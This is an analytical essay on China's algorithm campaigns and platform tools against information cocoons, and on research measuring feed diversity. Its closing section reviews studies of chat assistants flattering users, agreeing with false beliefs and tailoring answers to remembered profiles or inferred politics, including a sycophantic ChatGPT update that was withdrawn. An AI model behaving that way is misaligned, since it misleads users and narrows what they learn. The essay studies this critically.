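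### The campaigns of 2022 and 2026

The CAC had already run an algorithm campaign in 2022. It published the notice on 8 April, five weeks after the Provisions took effect, and DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) has the English text. As in 2026, the notice went to the Party cyberspace offices in the provinces. The 2022 title referred to "comprehensive governance" of algorithms, and the 2024 title to "typical issues". The change of approach was sensible because officials need to know where to start, and with a checklist they can open an app and look for the skip button.

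The next algorithm campaign covered services such as food delivery, ride-hailing and travel booking. In January 2026, according to the CAC's journal, the Party's cyberspace commission issued a trial "negative list" of practices that the algorithms of lifestyle service platforms must avoid. In May the CAC announced initial results. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports 63 improvements and 139 commitments from 14 platforms, including Meituan, Taobao, JD.com and Didi. These totals don't measure how much changed, since a redesigned system for assigning deliveries and a clearer help page could each count as one improvement.

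Most of this had little to do with cocoons. The journal describes changes to how platforms assign orders, estimate times, protect workers' safety and charge commission, as well as better appeals and more transparency. The travel site Qunar set up a task force on price transparency and price discrimination against repeat customers. It also promised stronger consent for personalised recommendations, and this promise comes closest to the 2024 checklist's items on feeds.

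Regulators can judge these services more easily than a news feed. A courier can compare the time the app allows for a delivery with the time it takes, and a traveller can compare the price of a room on two phones. The 2024 checklist already had a clear test for pricing. According to Cai, a platform may not set different original prices for different users buying the same product. Random coupons and discounts for new customers can still be legal, so the test leaves room for argument. But it starts from a price, and there is no agreed equivalent for identifying a cocoon.

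### Penalties and lawsuits

Campaigns rely on penalties set out in other laws. In the June 2026 notice on account names, the CAC told local offices to remind first-time offenders who had not verified their professional credentials, and to correct, mute, restrict or close accounts that impersonate officials. It told the offices to penalize platforms with serious problems "according to law", so an official still has to identify a law that the platform has broken.

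Article 12 gives officials no basis for penalizing a feed merely because it is narrow. A case might well begin with a complaint about cocoons, but the decision would have to rest on another violation, such as a missing off switch. A fine imposed solely for homogeneous recommendation would be open to challenge, although a company that depends on the regulator's goodwill might prefer to pay. This also makes it hard to measure the effect of penalties on cocoons, because a fine for hiding an off switch could reasonably be classified under personal data, user choice or cocoons.

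Users who sue face a similar problem, because they have no right to a varied feed and must show that the company infringed some other right. *“算”无遗“策”*, Pan Kaiwen's introduction to the law on algorithms, lists a privacy dispute among the landmark cases. Zhu Ye had searched Baidu, China's largest search engine, for terms including weight loss and abortion, and then saw related content on other websites. In June 2015 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ruled on appeal that Baidu's personalised recommendations had not infringed Zhu's right to privacy. Zhu had objected to being recognised rather than to seeing too little variety. The ruling came six years before the Personal Information Protection Law, so a court might now weigh the same facts differently.

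Many disputes over algorithms never reach a judgment. The lawyer Liu Xinyu told the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (2023) that most people don't sue because they have jobs and are unsure whether the law supports them. When someone with a strong case does sue, Liu said, the company would rather settle than have a ruling against it on record. Liu gave the example of customers overcharged for a plane ticket, most of whom accept if the airline site offers them five or ten free tickets.

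The other obstacle is evidence. In 2022 a young woman with legal training came to Liu about the dance videos she posted on a social platform. They usually drew a few hundred views, but one suddenly got dozens of times more, along with obscene comments. She suspected that the platform had tagged it as sexually suggestive and sent it to people who like such videos. Liu and his colleagues concluded that the logic, algorithms and tags behind the platform's choices would be very hard to obtain as evidence. The 2024 checklist would not have helped her much, because it lets users see the tags on their own interests, and she needed to see the tag on her video.

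Someone who sued over a cocoon would face these difficulties and would also have trouble proving a loss. The overcharged passenger can point to a sum of money, but the basketball fan would have to show what he lost by not seeing clips he had never heard of, and his viewing history suggests that he would have skipped them.

### Speed and relapse

The best argument for campaigns is their speed. The Provisions took about six months to go from public draft to rule in force, while the 2024 campaign lasted 82 days from its announcement. It reached many platforms at once, through provincial offices that already knew them, and covered details, such as pop-up reminders, that would look odd in a statute. Officials could also revise their demands for the next campaign without amending the law. Few companies want a dispute with four regulators, so the campaign gave an optional clause some practical force.

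That informality also means companies can't know how much scattering is enough, or whether later inspectors will use the same standard. Their easiest response is to add features that officials can see.

It is also unclear what the authorities would count as success. The CAC's journal lists the new functions and concludes that they have given the public a greater sense of benefit and security. It gives no figures on how many people use them or whether feeds have become more varied, so outsiders cannot tell from the list whether the functions have worked. The checklist included a request for companies to summarise their own results, so the CAC may hold such figures, but companies have an interest in choosing flattering ones.

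Wang and Zhang believe the rules and campaigns have had some effect. But they say the basic logic of recommendation hasn't changed, so a feed that widens when someone uses one of the new tools soon narrows again. They rely on their own observations and give no measurements. Still, relapse is plausible because a company only has to build a button once, but it loses clicks every day that its feed shows people less of what they click on, and that loss continues after inspections end.

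In a related area, the CAC opened a four-month campaign in July 2026 to protect children online, which Xinhua described in *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动*. In its second stage, officials were again to tell platforms not to build models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Article 8 had banned such models since March 2022. The repetition fits a pattern in which companies comply for the length of a campaign and officials then have to return, but it doesn't prove that the earlier efforts failed, since new apps appear every year and children are a special concern.

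Wang and Zhang propose that national research institutes, consumer associations or authoritative media regularly test the platforms' tools and publish a ranking. The tests would cover how easy the tools are to find and use, and how many users know about them. A platform could rank first even if its feed were as narrow as before, unless the testers also recorded what people saw.

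## Whether the platforms' new tools widen what people see

Most of the tools that platforms built in response to the 2024 checklist work only when a user activates them. According to Dou's report on a CAC announcement of 22 May 2025, Douyin introduced a page where users can look back at what they recently watched and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu launched a similar page with an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili also changed several features. The CAC mentioned two more tools, "cocoon assessment" and "one-tap cocoon breaking", without linking them to particular apps.

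### What the tools do to a feed

A tool can widen the basketball fan's feed only by changing the interests the system has recorded for him, altering the scores it gives to clips, or inserting clips that scored too low to appear. The companies disclose little about which of these their buttons do, so this table's last column is partly inference.

| Tool | What the user gets | Effect on the ranking |
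|---|---|---|
| Preference review (Douyin, Xiaohongshu) | A look back at recent content, with preferences to adjust | Changes the recorded interests behind the scores |
| Cocoon assessment | A picture of recent browsing habits | None until the user acts on it |
| "Explore More", one-tap cocoon breaking | A quick way out of the usual content | Probably inserts or promotes unfamiliar items, but the announcement gave no amount or duration |
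| Random perturbation (Douyin) | Nothing to press | Shakes the scores so that other topics sometimes win |

Douyin has explained its algorithm more fully than the buttons it gives users. Its president, Han Shangyou, announced a website about the algorithm on 30 March 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). Han said that Douyin groups similar clips and scatters them before they reach the user, much as Article 12 encourages. That August, Beijing's internet regulator told the large platforms it supervises to publish the basic rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

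The random perturbation appears in an interactive demonstration that Douyin added to its website, which Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* (2026) describes. Visitors drag a slider and watch a recommendation list go from uniform to varied. In a simple version, the system would add a separate random number to each clip's score. Suppose the fan's best basketball clip scores 0.60 and the best cooking clip 0.45. If the random numbers are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the cooking clip outscores the basketball clip about 3 per cent of the time. If they are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, it does so about 20 per cent of the time. The demonstration follows an imaginary user, so it doesn't show how much randomness Douyin adds for real users.

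Some of this widening may predate the tools. In January 2025, while officials were still verifying the campaign's results, Douyin's vice-president Li Liang said in an interview that the algorithm already explored users' interests and deliberately diversified what it recommended (Huanqiu, 2025, *抖音副总裁:平台无制造信息茧房动机*). A varied Douyin feed today is therefore weak evidence that the campaign caused the variety.

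### Hidden buttons and short trips

A CAC official acknowledged in the May 2025 announcement that the new functions were having little effect and that the quality of recommendations was still too low. In September 2026 Wang and Zhang, the science-popularization researchers, suggested why. They wrote that very few people use the tools because they are usually several layers down in the settings menu and platforms hardly ever mention them in the feed. A user who finds one gets only "a day trip outside the cocoon", they wrote, because the algorithm soon returns to the user's old interests unless the user responds eagerly and at once to the new material.

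These are observations, without usage figures, the number of accounts tried, or the number of days a feed took to narrow. The point about hidden menus is still easy to believe. A woman interviewed by CCTV said that her father watched health advice, that his phone showed him little else, and that older people who struggle with apps were probably most at risk. Her father is unlikely to look for a control in the third layer of a settings menu.

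Wang and Zhang want independent rankings of the tools, and they want the authorities to issue design guidelines for displaying the tools prominently. Platforms would have to introduce the tools to users every year through opening screens, pop-ups or messages, and inspectors would check that they had. Wang and Zhang also suggest a separate "knowledge exploration" mode and regular reports to users on what they have been watching.

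Another proposal would whitelist approved science publishers and give their posts an initial boost in the ranking. This would add a topic to many feeds and benefit the two researchers' own field, but it wouldn't make the algorithm show differing views. Only their "viewpoint balancer" would do that, by offering a good article from another angle after someone finishes one that takes a side on certain science-related social issues.

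A randomised experiment on a major short-video platform suggests that users don't always return to their old habits after a change to their recommendations ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' ranking scores for some users but not others. During the campaign week, late-night use in the first group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

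Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some of these users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. They call this state, in which a system gets too little feedback to change its policy, an "inaction zone". The boost moved the system out of it by making it show these users more celebrity content, and the system learned from their response.

The same mechanism can explain why the change is temporary. If the basketball fan presses "Explore More", gets ten clips about pottery and travel, and skips nine, the system learns mainly that he doesn't want pottery or travel. If one of the clips is about chess and he loves it, chess may stay in his feed. So a button's lasting effect depends a good deal on what it shows and how many tries the user gives it. Luo and colleagues looked at engagement and at how the feed shifted between categories, but not at whether it became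 broader overall, and a feed that gains celebrity clips can lose other topics.

### Simulated readers and surveyed ones

*Information Cocoons in Online Navigation* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to measure cocoons, defined a cocoon as a set of pages whose recommended links lead from any page in the set to any other, but never out of it. Its simulated readers clicked recommended links at random. On the website of the journal *Science*, 350 of 7,730 articles were in such cocoons, and these articles received about 95 per cent of the visits. A simulated reader who took 7,730 steps saw only 0.44 per cent of the articles, compared with about 63 per cent expected in a network with random links.

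Real readers can also use the search box, so these numbers describe the links better than they describe anyone's reading. Hou and colleagues also tested a remedy on real users of the video site iQiyi in November 2020. For one week, one component of the site's recommender picked five videos at random from the ten most similar to those a user had recently clicked, instead of the usual top five. The change affected two slots on the landing page and 5 per cent of users. These users played 73.22 per cent of the recommended videos they clicked, against 73.12 per cent for everyone else, and average playing time barely differed (61.37 and 61.33 minutes).

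The experiment did not measure the breadth of what people saw, and the ten videos were still very similar. It does suggest that loosening the ranking this slightly need not reduce a company's views.

Wang and colleagues tested whether news recommendations narrow over time. They ran seven algorithms through repeated rounds on reading records from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper site, using a program to simulate clicks. Most of the algorithms narrowed their recommendations, some more than others. On the Microsoft data, which has 20 topic categories, one algorithm's final lists of 20 articles covered 4.6 categories on average. Lists from another algorithm, which also uses outside knowledge about how subjects are related, covered 7.4.

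The five remedies did less than one might hope. On the Microsoft data, the most successful raised the average from 5.05 categories to 5.47, out of a possible 20. Adding random articles slightly reduced the number of categories on both datasets. Many people leave a cocoon by getting bored with a subject or taking up a new one, but the simulated readers could do neither.

Some of the published entropy scores also look wrong. A list of 20 articles can score at most log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, when every article is in a different subcategory. Wang and colleagues report 4.68 for one algorithm. They may have calculated entropy over something larger than a single list, but the plain category counts are safer to rely on.

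Surveys cover real users but measure only their impressions. Qu and Xu analysed 509 responses collected over ten days in August 2024. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once, using several survey questions to measure each concept. A one-point rise in how personalised people found their apps, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in how strongly they felt they were in a cocoon. About 85 per cent of that association was direct, and the rest ran through people's biases, their search habits and the variety of content they saw.

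Variety of information had the strongest link to weaker cocoons, partly because the survey questions for the two overlap. One "variety" item is about often reading material from different positions, and one "cocoon" item is about rarely seeing anything that conflicts with one's beliefs. Anyone who agrees with the first will tend to disagree with the second, whatever the app does. Qu and Xu acknowledge that one survey cannot establish cause and effect. For example, people with narrow tastes may notice more personalisation because their feeds are easier to get right.

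### The sceptics' evidence

Turning off personalisation doesn't seem to make people's opinions less polarised. The most relevant test is a field experiment on Douyin, reported in the 2022 paper *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*. The researchers gave participants incentives to turn off personalisation, or to stop using Douyin altogether, for four weeks. People who had turned off personalisation used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Opinion polarisation didn't change in either group.

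Gao et al. (2022), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, registered what appears to be the same experiment. It included both university students and the general public, and participants logged out of their accounts so that the algorithm stopped working for them. Gao et al. (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, registered a similar trial with general users. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and again included polarisation among its outcomes.

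Sceptics can also find support in Qu and Xu's own footnotes, which cite a 2023 *Nature* paper by Nyhan and colleagues, "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing", and a 2024 paper by Fu and colleagues based on a Chinese video platform, "Heavy Users Fail to Fall into Filter Bubbles". Oddly, Qu and Xu cite the second paper where they describe how algorithms and users' biases reinforce each other.

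In his 2025 interview, Li Liang of Douyin drew on a similar doubt, arguing that every way of distributing information has limits and that most people combine several. He added that Douyin has a commercial reason to break cocoons, because its main target is keeping users for the long term. This is plausible, since a bored user may leave. But a man who has happily watched little besides basketball for five years also counts as a success by that measure.

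The reply to the experiments is that polarisation is the wrong outcome to measure here, because exposure can narrow without making anyone's opinions more extreme. The basketball fan may hold mild views on everything and still never hear that his city plans to close the local hospital. Four weeks is also a short time to change opinions formed over years. The Douyin result weakens the claim that personalised feeds polarise people, but it does not show whether the feeds became broader when personalisation stopped.

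Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that the user matters as much as the algorithm. Qu and Xu also looked for combinations of conditions associated with strong cocoons. In one combination, confirmation bias and a lack of active searching were enough, without high personalisation as a core condition. Some people will ignore opposing material even when an app supplies it. After a platform experiment on harmful content, Kalra (2025) similarly concluded that piecemeal regulation of algorithms achieves little when users' behaviour doesn't change.

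### Why feeds are hard to measure

The choice of topic categories can greatly change the result. Wang and colleagues scored the same recommendations by broad category and by subcategory. For one algorithm, 96 per cent of the simulated clicks fell in categories the reader had clicked before, but only 64 per cent fell in familiar subcategories. A regulator using only the broad categories would think these readers were stuck in familiar topics, and would miss that more than a third of their clicks were in subcategories new to them.

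The algorithm's part is also difficult to separate from the user's. If the fan's history is all basketball, either the app offered him nothing else or he skipped everything else. Researchers can't tell which from his clicks alone. They therefore use automated accounts, which behave exactly as instructed, so any difference between two identical accounts must come from the platform. *News Diversity Under Algorithms* (2025) used such accounts on Douyin to study personalisation that the platform selects in advance and personalisation that users select themselves.

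Automated accounts are poor substitutes for real users, though. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes their behaviour as often artificial, and finds that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful videos on Douyin and Kuaishou (called Kwai in the study), notes that the platforms may recognise simulated accounts as bots, which could distort the content they serve them. Limits on data access also forced the researchers to pool the two platforms for some large-scale measures, so a regulator could hardly use those results to fine either platform.

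Researchers can survey users instead of using bots, but users can't report what an app never showed them, which was also the problem with Qu and Xu's survey. Outsiders can't simply trust the app's own explanations either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes an earlier test in which TikTok sometimes attributed a recommendation to something the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

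Low use of the switch that turns off personalisation is easier to study. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, registered a trial with 1,200 Douyin users. They planned to tell one group that turning off personalisation helps with overuse and another that it broadens their information, then swap the messages a week later. A third group would get irrelevant information. Screenshots would show who had used the switch, and a survey would follow up four weeks after the trial ended, when some users might have turned personalisation back on. The registration contains no results. Even good results would be better evidence about use of the switch than about what the feed shows, because the trial relies on users' own reports of which topics they prefer.

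### What a compliance test would have to measure

A workable test would start from the platform's logs of what it showed, including the clips that people skipped. It would need a list of topics fixed beforehand by the regulator, so that no company could make its feed look more varied by splitting basketball into three topics. It should report results for both broad and narrow topics, because the two can differ a lot.

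The measurement would also have to include all users, not just those who press the button. If 2 per cent of users press it and their feeds gain one bit of entropy, the average over all users rises by only 0.02 bits. A company that reported only on those who pressed it could truthfully claim a large improvement, though nearly every feed was unchanged.

The clearest test would be an experiment in which the platform shows the tool prominently to 10,000 randomly chosen users, gives another 10,000 no prompt, and compares what the two groups see over the next month. Measurements on the first day, after a week and after 30 days would show whether any change lasts, and so test Wang and Zhang's comparison to a day trip. The experiments at iQiyi and in Luo and colleagues' study show that large platforms can run such tests. Someone outside the company should choose the groups and check the logs, but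 that access would be difficult to get.

Measuring the diversity of viewpoints requires separate labels for them. Qu and Xu suggest that regulators have platforms report the entropy of sources and of positions, the share of similar items shown in a row, and how often users see content from outside their circle. Source diversity is the easiest of these to measure but perhaps the most misleading, because twenty outlets can carry the same agency report. Software can now attempt to label positions. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to identify each video's topic, and whether the video supported or opposed it, from the description, transcript and on-screen text. Chinese regulators could ask platforms to do the same, but they would first have to name the subjects on which a platform may show both sides.

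The test should also record viewing time. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the feed showed people new things they wanted to see, and they stayed up later to watch them. A platform with that result might pass the 2024 checklist's item on variety but fail the one on addiction.

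## How a chat assistant can narrow what a user learns

An inspector can sort the clips in a feed into topics and count them. A chat assistant usually gives a single answer, so any narrowing happens inside the text. An answer to one question doesn't need much topic diversity, but it can lack viewpoint diversity and so leave out facts that someone with another view would have raised.

Suppose two people in the same Chinese city, Lin and Zhao, ask the same assistant whether the city should ban petrol cars. Chinese assistants refuse some political questions, but they would probably answer this one. Lin, who drives a petrol taxi, opposes a ban, while Zhao, whose daughter has asthma, supports one. Both have left the assistant's memory on, so it uses notes from earlier conversations in later ones. The assistant could narrow what they learn by agreeing with whatever each of them says, by fitting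 its answers to its notes, or by giving both of them the same incomplete answer.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI companions ban a similar behavior, excessive catering to users, but general assistants also tend to be sycophantic.

Much of this narrowing probably comes from training on human approval. A model writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The company then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often.

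Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference for agreement can grow during training. In the usual reward model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r* is the score. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where β measures how hard the company pushes for high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

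Suppose Lin says something false about batteries, and that before this training the model would have agreed with him 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. After training, the model agrees 39 per cent of the time at β = 1, 49 per cent at β = 2 and 68 per cent at β = 4, although the raters preferred agreement only 60 per cent of the time. If it had started at 2 per cent because it was reliable on the subject, it would reach only 9 per cent at β = 4. Training therefore increases agreement most when the model might either agree or disagree, as it often might on a car ban.

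In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time, close to the figure in the example. But the preference was often strongest where the user was right, and in those cases an assistant should agree.

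The margin in favour of agreement also varies with who rates the answers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, but slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries.

The process went visibly wrong in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later.

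Chinese models also defer to users. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches, both with and without a line stating what the user believed. A wrong belief lowered accuracy in five of six settings, by up to 5.2 percentage points. Because this is a net figure, it understates how many answers changed. With step-by-step reasoning off, 12.1 per cent of DeepSeek's correct answers became wrong and 18.4 per cent became "uncertain". Turning reasoning on did not reliably prevent this. With it on, Qwen gave the user's wrong answer to 56.1 per cent of the questions on which it had been uncertain.

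The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and real assistants rarely answer that way, so these rates may not apply to the apps. Still, they suggest that Lin might miss out on a correct answer about batteries even if the assistant never agrees with him.

A chat assistant's agreement also affects how users judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

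*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but one-sided facts caused the change in attitudes. Removing compliments from an assistant's answers could therefore leave most of the effect on attitudes in place.

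An assistant can narrow what a user learns even when everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mathematically models an AI that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of sampling them fairly from the world. If Zhao asks where bans have worked, she might get five true success stories. If she takes them for a fair sample, she will reasonably become more certain that bans work, though she has learned little about how often they do. A rule that only required accurate answers wouldn't prevent this.

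### Fitting the answer to a remembered profile

With memory on, an assistant can also cater to opinions that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. The system saves a short note about the user, which works much like a user tag in a feed. It might record that Lin drives a petrol taxi and hates queuing at chargers. When he asks about the ban, the system adds the note to his question, and the model writes an answer that fits both. The model can therefore receive different inputs from Lin and Zhao even if they type the same question.

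Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without these histories. Giving the models a memory profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

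Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate how far the models' political explanations reflected their own views. Ratings were modestly higher when the history was included, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model had inferred the student's views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent.

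Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared sources of sycophancy and found that personalisation had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Past conversations also raised it, even when they were someone else's.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests an explanation for that last result, which would be odd if the assistant were carefully tailoring its answer to Lin. Only 5.5 per cent of the paper's sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, and most of the rest appeared whichever profile the model received. Any information about the user may make a model more agreeable. The smaller models also agreed more without visibly referring to the profile, so Lin might be unable to tell that the mention of his taxi had influenced the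 answer.

Memory can make an assistant more or less deferential, depending on its role. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Personalisation made models more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but made them abandon their positions more often when they acted as social peers. A general assistant plays both roles, sometimes within the same conversation.

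The study closest to Lin and Zhao is *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok. Simulated users hinted at different political leanings, without stating them, while discussing immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources, depending on the user. Real users may give fewer hints, but if chatbots adapt to them in the same way, each is in an information cocoon in the full sense.

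### Giving everyone the same answer

If Lin and Zhao cleared the assistant's memory of them and asked in the same neutral words, they might get almost the same answer, and another assistant might give them a similar one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions and found heavy repetition within and across models. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the metaphors appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

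The evidence that models converge on similar answers is weaker than it first looked. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, but the rest of the images were varied, and time was one of the least varied of 12 topics. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above the original study's similarity threshold for convergence, partly because any two answers to one prompt look alike. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for this. Without human answers for comparison, nobody can say how much of it is peculiar to machines, since people asked for a metaphor about time might well write about rivers too.

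*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis by Burn-Murdoch, used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots handle political and social questions. The chatbots differed in detail, but all nudged people away from the most extreme positions.

A shared answer is not a cocoon in Sunstein's sense, because it doesn't divide Lin from Zhao. Both have read the same thing, as they might have in a general newspaper. The answer also doesn't match what each of them already thinks, and it will probably annoy both.

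Giving everyone the same balanced answer can still leave people knowing less between them. Suppose there are eight good arguments about the ban, four on each side, and an answer has room for four. If the assistant gives Lin the four against and Zhao the four for, each sees only one side, so the entropy of the positions each reads is 0 bits, but together they know all eight arguments. If both get the same two for and two against, the entropy is 1 bit for each, but neither sees the other four arguments. With millions of users, those four could drop out of public debate without anyone being in a cocoon.

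An official who fears that citizens no longer hear the state's messages might even want everyone to get the same answer, if the state had some say in it.

### Conversations that correct and broaden

Several experiments have found that talking to a model can change minds for the better. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why. A model restated the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory by answering each participant's own reasons, and belief fell substantially.

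Costello and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 2,193 participants in total, in which they removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to persuade them, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the whole conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This fits with the finding that one-sided facts drive political attitudes apart, since content mattered more than manner in both cases.

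Chatbots can also soften political divisions. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots oppose the most polarised views of 1,035 participants, who became less polarised on those issues. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with 1,983 people in its first wave, used chatbots that took a party's side but departed from what people expect of that party.

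In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to disagree or to take a particular stance. The results show what a model can do with such instructions, but an assistant that Lin opens on his phone doesn't have them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested an ordinary chat assistant. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with the AI. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the AI than if they didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the AI would push them further apart.

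Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the other side's arguments. When they made the AI more sycophantic, the two groups converged less but still didn't move further apart than people without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the 2025 experiments on extremity. The shifts in those experiments came from models deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable.

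This is the best evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy creates cocoons. It doesn't contradict the work of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic AI with a more candid one, because an assistant that leans towards the user can be worse than a candid assistant and still better than no advice. But many people who ask an assistant about a car ban would otherwise have read something else, so a comparison with no advice overstates the assistant's benefit. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) makes a more demanding comparison, with internet search, and found that people learned about as much from the chatbot. That is reassuring about how much people learn, but they could still be learning mostly about one side.

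### The petrol-car question, step by step

Lin and Zhao's conversations could diverge at four points. The table shows a plausible bad case.

| Step | Lin, who opposes a ban | Zhao, who wants one |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks the assistant to confirm that a ban would ruin taxi drivers | Asks how much cleaner the air would be |
| Retrieved sources | Articles on drivers' costs and charging queues | Articles on exhaust fumes and children's lungs |
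| Answer | Five arguments against, three for | Five arguments for, three against |
| Suggested follow-ups | How drivers can object; what compensation they could get | Which cities have banned petrol cars; how soon a ban could start |

The narrowing may begin with the user's own questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial American issue, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used ordinary web search and others used a chat-based search system, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic, yet people using chat asked more one-sided questions than those using web search. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a model that shared the user's opinion increased this tendency.

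Those systems date from the first year or so of chat-based search, and their users may have been new to it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a newer study that tests 106 models on questions worded to invite agreement, cites a finding that sycophancy rises as a user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. Lin's wording is therefore riskier than Zhao's, although hers also leaves out half the subject.

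A search of a balanced library can still return unbalanced sources. A system that retrieves text by its similarity to the question will find articles about taxi drivers for Lin and articles about air for Zhao, even if the software has no bias. Memory can add to this difference if the system includes its notes in the search. The assistant may also send them to different outlets for further reading, as the chatbots did in *AI Pandering*.

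The answers' five-to-three split of arguments is close to the average that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, and it would pass a simple test for balance. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI search, counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided only if it lacks arguments for or lacks arguments against. An answer with seven arguments on one side and one on the other would also pass. To detect that imbalance, an auditor would have to count the arguments, and probably judge their strength, since an assistant can include a weak objection just to dismiss it.

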